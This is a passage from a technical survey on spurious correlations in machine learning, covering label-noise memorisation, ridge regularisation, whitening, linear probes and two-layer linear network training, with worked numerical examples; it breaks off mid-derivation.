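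The theorem also assumes that the core feature separates the clean data perfectly. Its assumption about norms is harder to check. Qiao and Low argue that spurious patterns are usually simpler, but note that in CelebA gender may be harder to learn than blond hair.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) made the spurious feature five times as large as the core feature, so it needed a smaller weight to have the same effect. It matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and no labels were flipped. Without nuisance features, their classifier learned the spurious feature first and then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority, the other 10% of examples. When they added nuisance features, it memorised the minority examples instead and did poorly on new ones. Memorisation can therefore do harm without any wrong labels if the classifier can use the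 spurious feature with a small enough weight.

Errors in the core feature are worse for the core classifier than label flips, because flips give both classifiers more examples to memorise, while errors in the core feature add examples only for the core classifier. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, introduced the layout with nuisance features that Qiao and Low adapted. In the original layout, the core feature is the label plus Gaussian noise, and the spurious feature is almost noiseless. If the core noise has variance 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. A core classifier would then have to memorise at least 160 of 1,000 examples, compared with ten for the spurious classifier, so the spurious classifier is favoured without any assumption about norms.

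### The classifier that training reaches

Qiao and Low remark after their proof that a classifier that mixes both features usually has a smaller norm than either of these two, so training can end at a mixture. Their theorem shows that gradient descent won't end at the purely core classifier when the theorem's condition holds, but it doesn't determine how much weight the background gets.

An idealised case has an exact answer. Let both features be exactly ±1, and let the nuisance vectors be exactly perpendicular with squared length s. On majority examples the features agree, so the score depends only on p, the core weight plus the spurious weight. On minority examples they disagree, and the score depends only on r, the core weight minus the spurious weight. An unflipped majority example falls short of the required margin by 1 − p and a flipped one by 1 + p, and each shortfall costs its square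 divided by s. The minority works the same way with r. If flips hit both groups at the same rate, the total squared norm is smallest at

p = (1 − 2η) · 2n_maj / (2n_maj + s)

r = (1 − 2η) · 2n_min / (2n_min + s)

where n_maj and n_min are the sizes of the two groups. The flip rate enters only through the common factor 1 − 2η, so the ratio of core to spurious weight is the same at every flip rate below one half. For 990 majority examples, 10 minority examples and s = 20, the weights are 0.745 and 0.245 with clean labels, and exactly half of that at η = 0.25. The squared norms are:

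| Classifier | η = 0 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Core and nuisance features | 0.98 | 37.75 |
| Spurious and nuisance features | 2.92 | 38.23 |
| All features | 0.75 | 37.69 |

The gap between the two pure classifiers narrows, as the counting argument predicts. But gradient descent approaches the solution in the last row, whose mix of features hasn't changed. The narrowing gap is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the learned classifier gives the background.

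Flips can still change the mix by chance, because r depends on the recorded labels of only ten minority examples. If five or more of those labels are flipped, the background gets at least as much weight as the bird. At η = 0.25, this happens in about 8% of training sets. The majority has 990 labels, so p barely varies.

Sagawa and colleagues' main theorem applies to the final classifier because it covers every set of weights that fits the training data. If the core feature's noise has variance of at least 1, the spurious feature is nearly noiseless and there are enough nuisance features, worst-group error is at least two thirds. With no nuisance features and all groups weighted equally, that error can be below one quarter. The theorem is for data whose labels are not flipped after the data are generated. It also requires at least 100 minority examples that make up no more than one in 2,001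 of the training set, so it applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples.

### Qiao and Low's simulation

To test the effect of flipped labels, Qiao and Low trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 5 core, 5 spurious and 3,000 nuisance features. Each core feature was the true label plus noise of variance 0.25. Each spurious feature was a background sign plus noise of the same variance, and the sign matched the true label in 99% of examples. By design, the core features were no harder to use than the spurious ones. They added a very small ridge penalty, which penalises the squared size of the weights.

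With clean labels, the classifier was almost perfect on new minority examples. As the flip rate rose, minority error increased much faster than majority error. In a version with one core and one spurious feature, the decision boundary tilted steadily towards the background. The spurious classifier's norm began above the core classifier's and tended to fall below it as noise increased. Mixing the features with a random projection gave similar results.

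The idealised case has neither the tilt nor the crossing of norms. The tilt most likely arises because the simulated features are noisy. When labels are clean, the weights can grow until most examples reach the required margin without any memorising. The easy majority examples then stop influencing the solution, which depends instead on the hard examples, including the minority. Flipped labels prevent this because larger weights make every flipped example harder to memorise. The weights stay small, nearly every example falls short of the margin, and the solution moves towards ordinary least squares on the whole training set.

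As with illegible digits, the background helps make up for the noisy core features, and with unlimited data least squares would give it 35% of the weight. The average margin on minority examples would then be only 29% of that on majority examples. Memorising the flips also adds a random shift to each test score, because fingerprints in a finite number of dimensions are never exactly perpendicular. Random shifts of the same size push far more minority than majority examples across the boundary, which fits the errors Qiao and Low found. The crossing of the norms is harder to explain, but it may partly reflect the ridge penalty, since penalised classifiers need not fit the labels equally closely.

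If this account is right, fitting wrong labels shouldn't harm the minority as long as its margin is protected. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) supports this with a theorem about linear classifiers that have far more features than examples. The theorem assumes that the training loss is suitably adjusted for group imbalance and that only a small constant fraction of labels are flipped. Worst-group error then approaches the flip rate as the number of features grows, even though the classifier fits every flipped label.

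Qiao and Low also assume that training finds the spurious feature first and then either memorises the exceptions or learns the core feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for that order by approximating a neural network as linear in its parameters. If a fraction α of examples belongs to the majority, the spurious feature is learned first when its strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature. At α = 0.99, it has to be about 2% stronger than the core feature. The two are equally strong in Qiao and Low's simulation, so by this condition the spurious feature should not be learned first. Label flips shouldn't change that, since they weaken both features equally. The order matters only if training stops early, because a linear classifier trained for long enough ends up the same either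 way.

### Shifts that move the nuisance features

In Qiao and Low's test data, nuisance features have the same distribution as in training, so the weights that store memorised labels add only random error. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, examine shifts in the nuisance features themselves. Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Sanyal and colleagues show that memorised label noise can reverse this pattern.

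Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that puts nonzero weight on k nuisance features. At test, a random shift is added to the nuisance features and the core features stay the same. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every nonzero nuisance weight has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift points against the weights. It lowers the score by at least g for each unit of total absolute nuisance weight.
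- The scores of the examples classified as positive are at most τgk.

If c is the largest of those scores and σ measures the random spread of the shift in each feature, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction negative is at least

1 − exp(−k(τg − c/k)² / (2σ²M²))

The average change in the score grows in proportion to the number of nuisance features, k, while the random variation grows only with the square root of k. Suppose a classifier has 100 nuisance weights of size 0.1, and each nuisance feature moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 2.5, so a score of 2 becomes −0.5 even though every weight is small.

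Label noise matters because it creates these nuisance weights. Sanyal and colleagues prove that when the smallest-norm solution interpolates noisy labels, at least one nuisance weight is large, provided the noise meets a technical condition. The theorem requires a lower limit on every nonzero weight, which this result doesn't establish, so they rely on a simulation for the rest.

The simulation has one core feature, 299 nuisance features and, by default, 300 training examples with 20% of labels flipped. Sanyal and colleagues trained logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They then shifted each nuisance feature by 0.25, about 0.8 of its standard deviation, in the direction opposite to the sign of its trained weight.

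With clean labels, larger training sets improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. With flipped labels, they still improved accuracy on ordinary data but reduced it on shifted data. The number of nuisance features the classifier used and their average weight also grew faster with training set size when more labels were flipped. Stronger penalties improved accuracy on both kinds of data, but with flipped labels, larger training sets still reduced accuracy on shifted data at every penalty strength tested.

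This is close to a worst-case shift because it depends on the signs of the trained weights. If the signs of the shift were random, 100 weights of 0.1 would typically change the score by about 0.25 rather than 2.5. Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the average shift and the worst direction. The negative relation between the two accuracies was strongest when the angle was near zero and gradually turned positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. They correctly argue that a real shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights. But a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to them, so the harm is large only if something aligns the shift with the memorised noise.

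A spurious correlation might do that, and Sanyal and colleagues tested one in their image experiments. They trained small networks of different widths on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label. Accuracy on the training distribution and on data with a weaker colour correlation rose together when label noise was low, but moved in opposite directions when it was high. Colour seems to follow the flipped label, as in the original dataset. If so, the flips are core noise, which favours colour even without memorisation, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of memorisation.

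The satellite-image experiment has a better control. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the type of site matched the region of the world, and they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, an extreme rate. The test images came from a later period. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the later images. The relation was positive without label noise. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that trained on the noisy labels but didn't fit all of them because of early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller width. These networks had equally noisy labels, so noise alone doesn't reverse the relation. But these settings change more than memorisation, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate its effect.

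### Why more data can help or hurt

Qiao and Low found that collecting more data reduced error in every group despite label noise, while Sanyal and colleagues found that more data made accuracy under their shift worse. Both can be true of the same classifier. In the idealised case above, with η = 0.25 and s = 20, ten times as much data has these effects:

| | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
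| Minority examples | 10 | 100 |
| Background's share of the weight on bird and background | 25% | 4.5% |
| Squared norm of the nuisance weights | 37.5 | 375 |

More minority examples increase the training loss from relying on the background, so the classifier relies on it less. This helps when the relation between background and label changes at test time, which is the shift that Qiao and Low consider. But the larger dataset also contains 2,500 wrong labels instead of 250, and the classifier has to memorise all of them in its nuisance weights, so a shift directed against those weights does more damage.

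This assumes that the nuisance features outnumber the examples. If their number stays fixed while the dataset grows, the classifier eventually can't fit every wrong label. With unlimited data, the nuisance weights return to zero, and Sanyal and colleagues' shift does no harm. More data can therefore hurt only over a limited range of dataset sizes, though for a large network that range may include every dataset someone could realistically collect.

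### Memorisation comes late

Early stopping can help because networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for a two-layer convolutional network with a nonlinear activation. Each input has one patch with a signal that depends on the true label and another with random noise. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the true class of every example, including those with flipped labels. In the second stage, it memorises a constant fraction of the flipped examples through their noise patches.

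The theorem's bound on test error is close to zero if training stops after the first stage and the patches have enough dimensions. If training continues until the loss is nearly zero, test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates. This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every image contains the noise patch of a training example with fresh noise of the same variance added. As in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, memorisation increases test error when the test data activate the weights that store the memorised noise.

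An image network trained on two classes of photographs with 20% of labels flipped went through the same two stages. Its accuracy on the flipped labels first fell and then climbed to 100%. The pattern also depends on the wrong labels staying fixed throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training that deliberately adds random label noise to the updates. Memorisation then stays within a constant range while the network keeps learning the signal, because there is no fixed set of wrong labels to memorise.

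None of this theory includes a background that correlates with the label, and adding one complicates the common remedy of discarding high-loss examples as probable errors. The 2025 analysis of flipped labels justifies this remedy because, at the end of the first stage, every correctly labelled example has a logistic loss of at most log 2 and every flipped example has a loss of at least log 2. But Fazla and Hashemi prove that when the model learns the spurious feature first, the same threshold separates majority from minority examples early in training. A correctly labelled gull in a forest would then have a high loss, just like a mislabelled gull at sea, and discarding both would remove some of the few examples that favour the core feature.

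## How ridge penalties and feature scale add spurious weight

Regularisation limits memorisation, but it can also move weight onto the background. A ridge penalty of strength λ adds λ|w|² to the average loss. If two features are correlated, splitting the weight between them gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one, even when only one of them matters.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study this effect in the earlier case where the background follows the clean signal and unpenalised least squares gives it no weight. The label is again x₁β + ε, where ε is independent noise with variance σ².

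Their measure of learned spurious correlation, C, is the covariance between an example's label y and the model's prediction after the example's core part is replaced with that of an unrelated example. Only the background still connects the prediction to y, so a model that ignores the background has C = 0. For a linear predictor with one core feature and one spurious feature, C is the product of the spurious feature's weight, the covariance between the two features, and β.

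Without a penalty, the least-squares weights are

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

where X holds the training inputs and w* = (β, 0) holds the true weights. The noise averages to zero whatever the inputs are, so the spurious weight and C average to zero too. In any one training set, the spurious weight is slightly positive or negative by chance. The formula requires at least as many examples as features, since XᵀX has no inverse otherwise.

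### A two-feature example

With unlimited data and a penalty τ, the best weights solve

(Σ + τI)w = Σw*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and I is the identity matrix. Suppose both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the true weights are (1, 0). For τ = 0.5, the two equations are

1.5w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

0.9w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 0.9

and the solution is w₁ = 0.69/1.44 = 0.48 and w₂ = 0.45/1.44 = 0.31.

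The reason is easiest to see in the sum and difference of the two features. The true weights (1, 0) equal 0.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, −1). Because the features mostly move together, the data have variance 1.9 along (1, 1) and only 0.1 along (1, −1). A ridge penalty multiplies the weight along a direction of variance v by v/(v + τ), so it keeps 79% of the (1, 1) part but only 17% of the (1, −1) part. The background keeps some weight because too little of the (1, −1) part remains to cancel it.

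| Penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Added error, same distribution | Added error, features uncorrelated at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.076 | 0.369 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.547 | 0.743 |

The spurious weight peaks at τ = √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 and then falls, because a strong penalty shrinks every weight. But the background's share of the total weight keeps growing, and the ratio of the two weights approaches 0.9 to 1. A low C can therefore come from a model that hardly predicts anything, so C should be interpreted alongside the error.

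### Why large features get more weight

If the background is multiplied by 3, as if recorded in different units, and nothing else changes, unpenalised least squares still gives it no weight. With τ = 0.5, the weights become 0.32 on the core feature and 0.19 on the rescaled background. One unit of the old background is three units of the new one, so the background's weight in the old units is 0.58.

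| Background multiplied by | Core weight | Spurious weight, in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The larger background now outweighs the core feature, even though it carries no extra information. A feature three times as large needs only one third the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, and the penalty on that weight is one ninth as large.

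Repetition works the same way. Nine identical background pixels can share a weight, which also divides the penalty by nine. Bombari and Mondelli use this to make precise the common idea that models tend to learn "simple" features. Background pixels tend to vary together, so most of their variance lies in a few directions, which a ridge model can use with little penalty.

### From unlimited to limited data

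Real training sets are finite, and their Theorem 1 handles this by replacing the chosen penalty λ with an effective penalty τ. When the numbers of features and examples are both large and of similar size, C is very likely to be close to its value for unlimited data with penalty τ, where τ solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) Σₖ vₖ/(vₖ + τ)

Here n is the number of examples and vₖ is the variance of the inputs along their k-th principal direction. The right-hand side is positive, so τ is always larger than λ.

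Suppose the input contains 400 independent pairs like the one above, and only the core feature of the first pair affects the label. With 2,000 examples, λ = 0.40 gives τ = 0.5, and with 1,000 examples, λ = 0.31 gives the same τ. With 400 examples, there are fewer examples than features, and τ approaches 0.44 as λ goes to zero. The first pair then gets average weights of 0.50 and 0.31 with almost no explicit penalty. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the training labels exactly has the same effect as a ridge penalty.

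Three upper bounds on the size of C show what it depends on:

- C is at most the largest covariance between a core direction and a spurious direction. If the features are uncorrelated, there is nothing spurious to learn.
- C is at most the square of the largest input variance, divided by τ. A very strong penalty therefore pushes C towards zero.
- C is at most τ times a factor that grows with the largest variance in the background and shrinks as the core feature explains less of the background. A weak penalty, or a background with plenty of variation of its own, therefore keeps C small.

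At τ = 0.5, the three bounds for the two-feature example are loose: they are 0.9, 7.2 and 2.1, while C is 0.28. The third bound becomes accurate as τ approaches zero. At τ = 0.05, it is 0.21 and C is 0.14.

### How label noise makes a penalty worthwhile

The noise variance σ² doesn't appear in the limiting formula for C, so if λ stays fixed, noisier labels don't change the average spurious weight. But people usually choose λ to minimise error on held-out data, and the best choice depends on the noise.

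For large n, the test loss on data like the training data is close to

L = (σ² + B(τ)) / (1 − D(τ))

B(τ) is the error from shrinking the weights, the same quantity as in the fifth column of the first table. D(τ) measures how freely the model can fit noise. It equals the sum of vₖ²/(vₖ + τ)² over all directions, divided by n, so without a penalty it is the number of features divided by the number of examples.

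Near τ = 0, B grows only in proportion to τ², so it adds almost nothing to the loss when the penalty is small. The fall in D lowers the loss immediately, by an amount proportional to σ². With any label noise, the loss therefore starts to fall as the penalty rises from zero. Without noise, and with more examples than features, the unpenalised model already has zero loss, so a penalty can only raise it.

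When the signal is spread evenly over the principal directions, the best λ is the number of features per example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) recount this 2018 result by Dobriban and Wager in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. The 400-pair example has 800 features, 2,000 examples and true weights of squared length 1, so the best penalty is λ = 0.4σ².

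| Label noise σ² | Best λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Added error under shift, no penalty | Added error under shift, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 3.51 | 0.52 |

So independent label noise does bring in spurious weight, but only through the choice of penalty.

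The last two columns give the average error, beyond the label noise, when all 800 features are uncorrelated at test. Although the penalty adds spurious weight on average, it reduces this error. Without a penalty, the spurious weights average zero but vary widely from one training set to another, because nearly identical features are hard to tell apart in noisy data. These random weights add more error than the smaller, systematic ones that the penalty creates.

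Patil and colleagues prove part of this more generally. If only the input distribution changes at test time, and there are fewer features than examples, the best ridge penalty is still positive. If the relation between inputs and label changes instead, the best penalty can be negative, which rewards large weights. The model of Ye and colleagues also has this second kind of change.

Bombari and Mondelli describe a trade-off between ordinary test loss and C. Their Proposition 5.3 assumes that the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that there are enough examples per feature. Under these assumptions, the penalty λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still increases with λ. Someone who tunes λ on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the background, and a slightly smaller λ would reduce C.

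For the pairs above with σ² = 0.25, their condition for enough data requires more than 1,000 examples per feature, while MNIST has about 30 by their count. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and at σ² = 0.25 the conclusion holds with only 2.5 examples per feature. At σ² = 1 the conclusion narrowly fails, because the best effective penalty is slightly above 0.44, where C peaks.

### A hidden penalty in wide models

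A *random-features model* is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. It multiplies the input by a random matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and trains only the weights on the outputs. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when the number p of random features is much larger than n, this model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the ridge penalty

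λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²)

where 2d is the number of input features. μ₁² measures the linear part of the nonlinear function and μ̃² measures the rest.

The first term remains even when λ is zero. It arises because the nonlinear part of the random features is nearly unique to each example, much like the nuisance features used to memorise labels. The model can fit whatever the linear part misses with that nonlinear part, so it can interpolate the training labels while its linear part behaves as if it were penalised.

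With 800 input features, 2,000 examples and the common tanh function, the hidden penalty is roughly 0.05. In the 400-pair example, a penalty of that size gives the relevant background an average weight of 0.19. A nearly linear function has a hidden penalty about a tenth as large, and with such a function C was close to zero at λ = 0 in their experiment.

An earlier paper, *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), also finds a hidden penalty, but compares the model with kernel regression, the limit of infinitely many random features. That penalty comes from the limited number of features and vanishes in wide models that have no explicit penalty. The penalty relative to linear regression comes from the nonlinearity, so it remains as the model gets wider, but it is proportional to 1/n and shrinks with more data.

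### Coloured digits, boats and trucks

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on handwritten zeros coloured mostly blue and ones coloured mostly red. Their paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of the correlation, which imply that digit and colour agreed in either 93% or 98% of images. Unlike the original Colored MNIST, their dataset has no flipped labels. As λ rose from near zero, linear regression's C climbed from near zero to a peak around λ = 10 and then fell. Around λ = 0.1, ordinary test loss was falling while C was rising, as expected from the trade-off. Synthetic Gaussian data gave the same pattern, with a peak near λ = 1.

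For a more natural case, they took 10,000 boats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the background. Adding random noise to the border spreads its variance over more directions, so the border should become harder to use. As they added noise, C fell and ordinary test loss rose, both for linear regression and for random features. But the noise also weakens the border's correlation with the class, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of variance. The division into centre and border is also rough, since a large boat reaches the border and a small one leaves water in the centre.

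They also trained a two-layer network on both datasets, this time without freezing the first layer. The network's C stayed well above zero even with almost no explicit penalty, while linear regression's did not. The random-features result could explain this, though it covers only networks with a frozen first layer.

### Whitening the features

If scale causes part of the problem, one remedy is to remove differences in scale before fitting the classifier. *Whitening* transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege and colleagues whiten a trained network's representation and then fit a new linear classifier to it.

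To whiten centred data, write each input in terms of its principal directions and divide coordinate k by √vₖ, its standard deviation. If uₖ is the classifier's weight on the new coordinate, the original weight along that direction is uₖ/√vₖ. The scores don't change, but the squared length of the original weights becomes

|w|² = Σₖ uₖ²/vₖ

An ordinary ridge penalty is therefore smallest when the classifier uses the directions with the largest variance. Fitting the classifier after whitening replaces that penalty with Σₖ uₖ², which equals wᵀΣ̂w, where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. This is the average squared score, so the penalty now discourages large predictions instead of large weights.

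With squared loss and unlimited data, whitening changes the equation for the best weights to (Σ + τΣ)w = Σw*, whose solution is w*/(1 + τ). In the two-feature example with τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.67 and 0, so whitening removes all the spurious weight that the penalty had added.

*Standardisation*, the more common step of scaling each feature separately to variance 1, would have changed nothing here, because both features already had variance 1 when the ridge penalty gave the background a weight of 0.31. Standardisation doesn't remove the correlation between the features, so their sum and their difference still have unequal variances.

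### What whitening can't remove

Holstege and colleagues analyse an interpolating classifier on data laid out as in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem. The spurious feature is now γ(a + noise), where a is a background sign that usually matches the label and γ sets the scale. The theorem assumes equally many examples of each class and the same noise variance in the core and spurious features.

The proof starts by showing that whitening makes the training examples almost exactly perpendicular. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 then give each of them a margin of exactly 1. As the numbers of examples and nuisance features grow in a fixed ratio, the two weights of interest approach

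Σ⁻¹b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the core and spurious features, and b lists their average products with the label.

This is also the formula for unpenalised least squares with unlimited data, as a short derivation confirms. The mean squared error of the weights w is

wᵀΣw − 2wᵀb + 1

for labels of ±1, and its slope is zero when Σw = b. Let η_core² and η_spu² be the variances of the Gaussian noise, let ρ be the average product of label and background sign, and divide out the scale γ. The solution is

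core weight = (1 − ρ² + η_spu²)/Q

spurious weight = ρη_core²/Q

Q = (1 + η_core²)(1 + η_spu²) − ρ²

The theorem gives these limits for equal noise variances. The proof's derivation of Σ⁻¹b doesn't assume equal variances, so the same formulas hold when the variances differ.

The simulation by Holstege and colleagues provides numbers for a check. Both noise variances are 0.01, and the background sign matches the label in 90% of examples, so ρ = 0.8. The formulas give weights of 0.973 and 0.021, which satisfy both equations in Σw = b up to rounding:

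1.01 × 0.973 + 0.8 × 0.021 = 1.00

0.8 × 0.973 + 1.01 × 0.021 = 0.80

If the core noise variance rises to 1 and everything else stays the same, the weights become 0.27 on the core feature and 0.58 on the background, so on average the classifier follows the background when the two disagree. The scale γ has no effect on this because the formulas depend only on the noises and the correlation. As the correlation between the background sign and the label approaches 1, the ratio of core to spurious weight approaches η_spu² to η_core², as in the model of Ye and colleagues. With whitening, the classifier therefore no longer favors large features, but it still favors less noisy ones.

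The classifier can also be far from the limit. In the original coordinates, the whitened classifier is the smallest-norm least-squares solution that interpolates the raw data, which has an implicit penalty. From the equations in the proof, this penalty is about R(1 − n/q)/n, where R is the total variance of the q nuisance features. The simulation has R = 400 and n = 1,000, so the penalty is 0.2 for q = 2,000. With the original noise levels and the background at its simulated scale of γ = 5, the weights would then be about 0.64 and 0.28 instead of 0.97 and 0.02.

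### Simulation and benchmark results

In that simulation, Holstege and colleagues varied the number of nuisance features and tested on data where the background was unrelated to the label. Without whitening, accuracy dropped as they added nuisance features, as in the experiment by Bayat and colleagues. With whitening, accuracy was almost perfect in every group when there were fewer nuisance features than examples, and stayed well above the unwhitened result when there were more.

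Whitening with the raw sample covariance did poorly when the number of samples was about equal to the number of dimensions. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviation inflates them greatly. For their main results, Holstege and colleagues use a *shrinkage estimator*, which adjusts the estimated variances to avoid these extreme values.

On real data, they fine-tuned standard networks, whitened the representations and fitted a logistic classifier with a ridge penalty. They chose the penalty using class labels but no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, so standardisation was about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With a newer image network, standardisation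 did about as well as whitening on CelebA, but the other results were similar to those above.

In the third benchmark, MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are the spurious feature, since they are more common in contradictions. Whitening moved the classifier towards directions with less variance but made no significant difference, probably because negation doesn't correspond to a high-variance direction in the representation. Negation words may also be genuinely useful for the task.

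Whitening also helped less when combined with methods that already target spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, it improved Deep Feature Reweighting and a related method that gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the original network. Most other combinations showed no significant change in worst-group accuracy, and one lost 0.8 points.

### When small features are the spurious ones

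Whitening helps only if the spurious feature has the larger variance. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe the opposite problem. They fit *linear probes*, linear models that read a quantity from a network's internal activations, and ask whether the network itself uses the direction that the probe finds. Along a principal direction of variance v, the probe's weight is

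c/(v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's sample covariance with the target and λ is the penalty on the summed loss. Even a direction unrelated to the target has a small c by chance, typically in proportion to √(v/n). Without a penalty, its weight is then proportional to 1/√(vn), which becomes very large as v approaches zero. A ridge penalty stops this growth.

In Llama-2-7B, a language model, they fitted probes for people's birth years using 8,000 prompts. They then copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's, to see whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. The squared error after the swap was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as without any swap. It was 7.1 for the best ridge probe, close to the 6.4 for a direction they had trained specifically for this test. Penalties stronger than the best one increased the error.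 They chose the penalty by the outcome of the swap, and might have chosen a different one by ordinary prediction error.

The unpenalised probe also failed on a small transformer when the data included every possible input sequence up to a fixed length, so chance correlations from sampling can't be the only cause. "Spurious" here refers to directions the network doesn't use, rather than to correlations that change at test. But the arithmetic is the same, and it explains why whitening needs a careful estimate of the small variances.

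The choice of training algorithm raises the same issue. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare stochastic gradient descent, which tends to learn strong features first, with Muon, an optimiser that learns strong and weak features at more equal rates. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the class, and then tested on digits without the pixel. Gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was intense. Learning strong features first helped as long as the digit was a stronger feature than the pixel.

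## What retraining the last layer can recover in a two-layer linear network

After ERM trains both layers of f(x) = xWb on unlimited data with the spurious correlation, Wb equals the least-squares weights (αβ, (1 − α)γ). Last-layer retraining replaces only b, so whether it can remove the background from this mixture depends on what else W contains.

### How the two layers learn

W has one row for each of the d input numbers and one column for each of the m features, so every feature is a weighted sum of the inputs. Ye and colleagues analyse *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write v = Wb for the combined weights, and g for the average over the training data of each input times the current error:

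g = E[xᵀ(y − xv)]

The two layers then change at the rates

dW/dt = g bᵀ

db/dt = Wᵀg

Column j of W moves at the rate bⱼg, so at any moment all the features move along g, at different speeds and sometimes in reverse. Every update to W therefore has *rank one*, meaning that its columns are all multiples of a single column. This happens because the network has a single output, so each example produces one error, which is used to update every feature. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) finds the same property in the first layer of deeper linear networks.

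Training ends when g is zero, which happens at the least-squares weights. On the way there, v changes direction. Take scalar features, very small starting weights and a core signal x₁β of variance s². The first predictions are close to zero, so g is simply the average product of input and label:

(s², s² + η_core²)

The background gets the larger entry however noisy it is, because it copies the whole label, including the core noise. For s² = 1 and the earlier noise variances of (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) for the core and spurious features, the network starts out along (1, 1.1) and (1, 1.4) and only later turns towards (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The turn is slow because the two features are strongly correlated. In both cases, the input variance is about ten times as large along the direction the features share as along the one that separates them.

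One quantity stays fixed throughout training:

WᵀW − bbᵀ

WᵀW and bbᵀ both change at the rate bgᵀW + Wᵀgbᵀ, so their difference stays constant. Ye and colleagues take this property from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which studies the same network. If the difference is zero at the start, WᵀW always equals bbᵀ, so W has rank one. At the end of training, every column of W is then a multiple of (αβ, (1 − α)γ), so even a network with a thousand features has only this one mixture, at different scales. This holds approximately when the starting weights are small and random.

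*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fixed difference also determines the path of a network with one feature. If b starts much larger than W, the combined weights follow the same path as in ordinary linear regression. If W starts much larger, b first fits the data as well as it can along W's starting direction, and W turns only slowly. With unlimited data and an invertible input covariance, both paths end at the least-squares direction, except from a negligible set of starting points that lead training to get stuck.

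### Retraining a single feature

With one feature, W is a single column that points along (αβ, (1 − α)γ), and b is a single number. In the retraining data the background is only noise, x₂ = ε_spu, so the feature is proportional to

αx₁β + (1 − α)ε_spu·γ

Retraining can multiply this by any number c, but it can't change the ratio of its two parts. If p = cα is the share of the core signal that the new predictor recovers, its weight on the background noise is

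p(1 − α)/α = pη_core²/η_spu²

The prediction therefore misses a part (1 − p)x₁β of the signal and adds background noise with variance p²η_core⁴/η_spu². On top of the unavoidable η_core², the mean squared error has an excess of

(1 − p)²s² + p²η_core⁴/η_spu²

Setting the slope to zero gives the best share:

p = s² / (s² + η_core⁴/η_spu²)

This is the classical attenuation formula again, with η_core⁴/η_spu² as the noise variance of the feature once it has been scaled so that the core signal has weight 1. The remaining excess is

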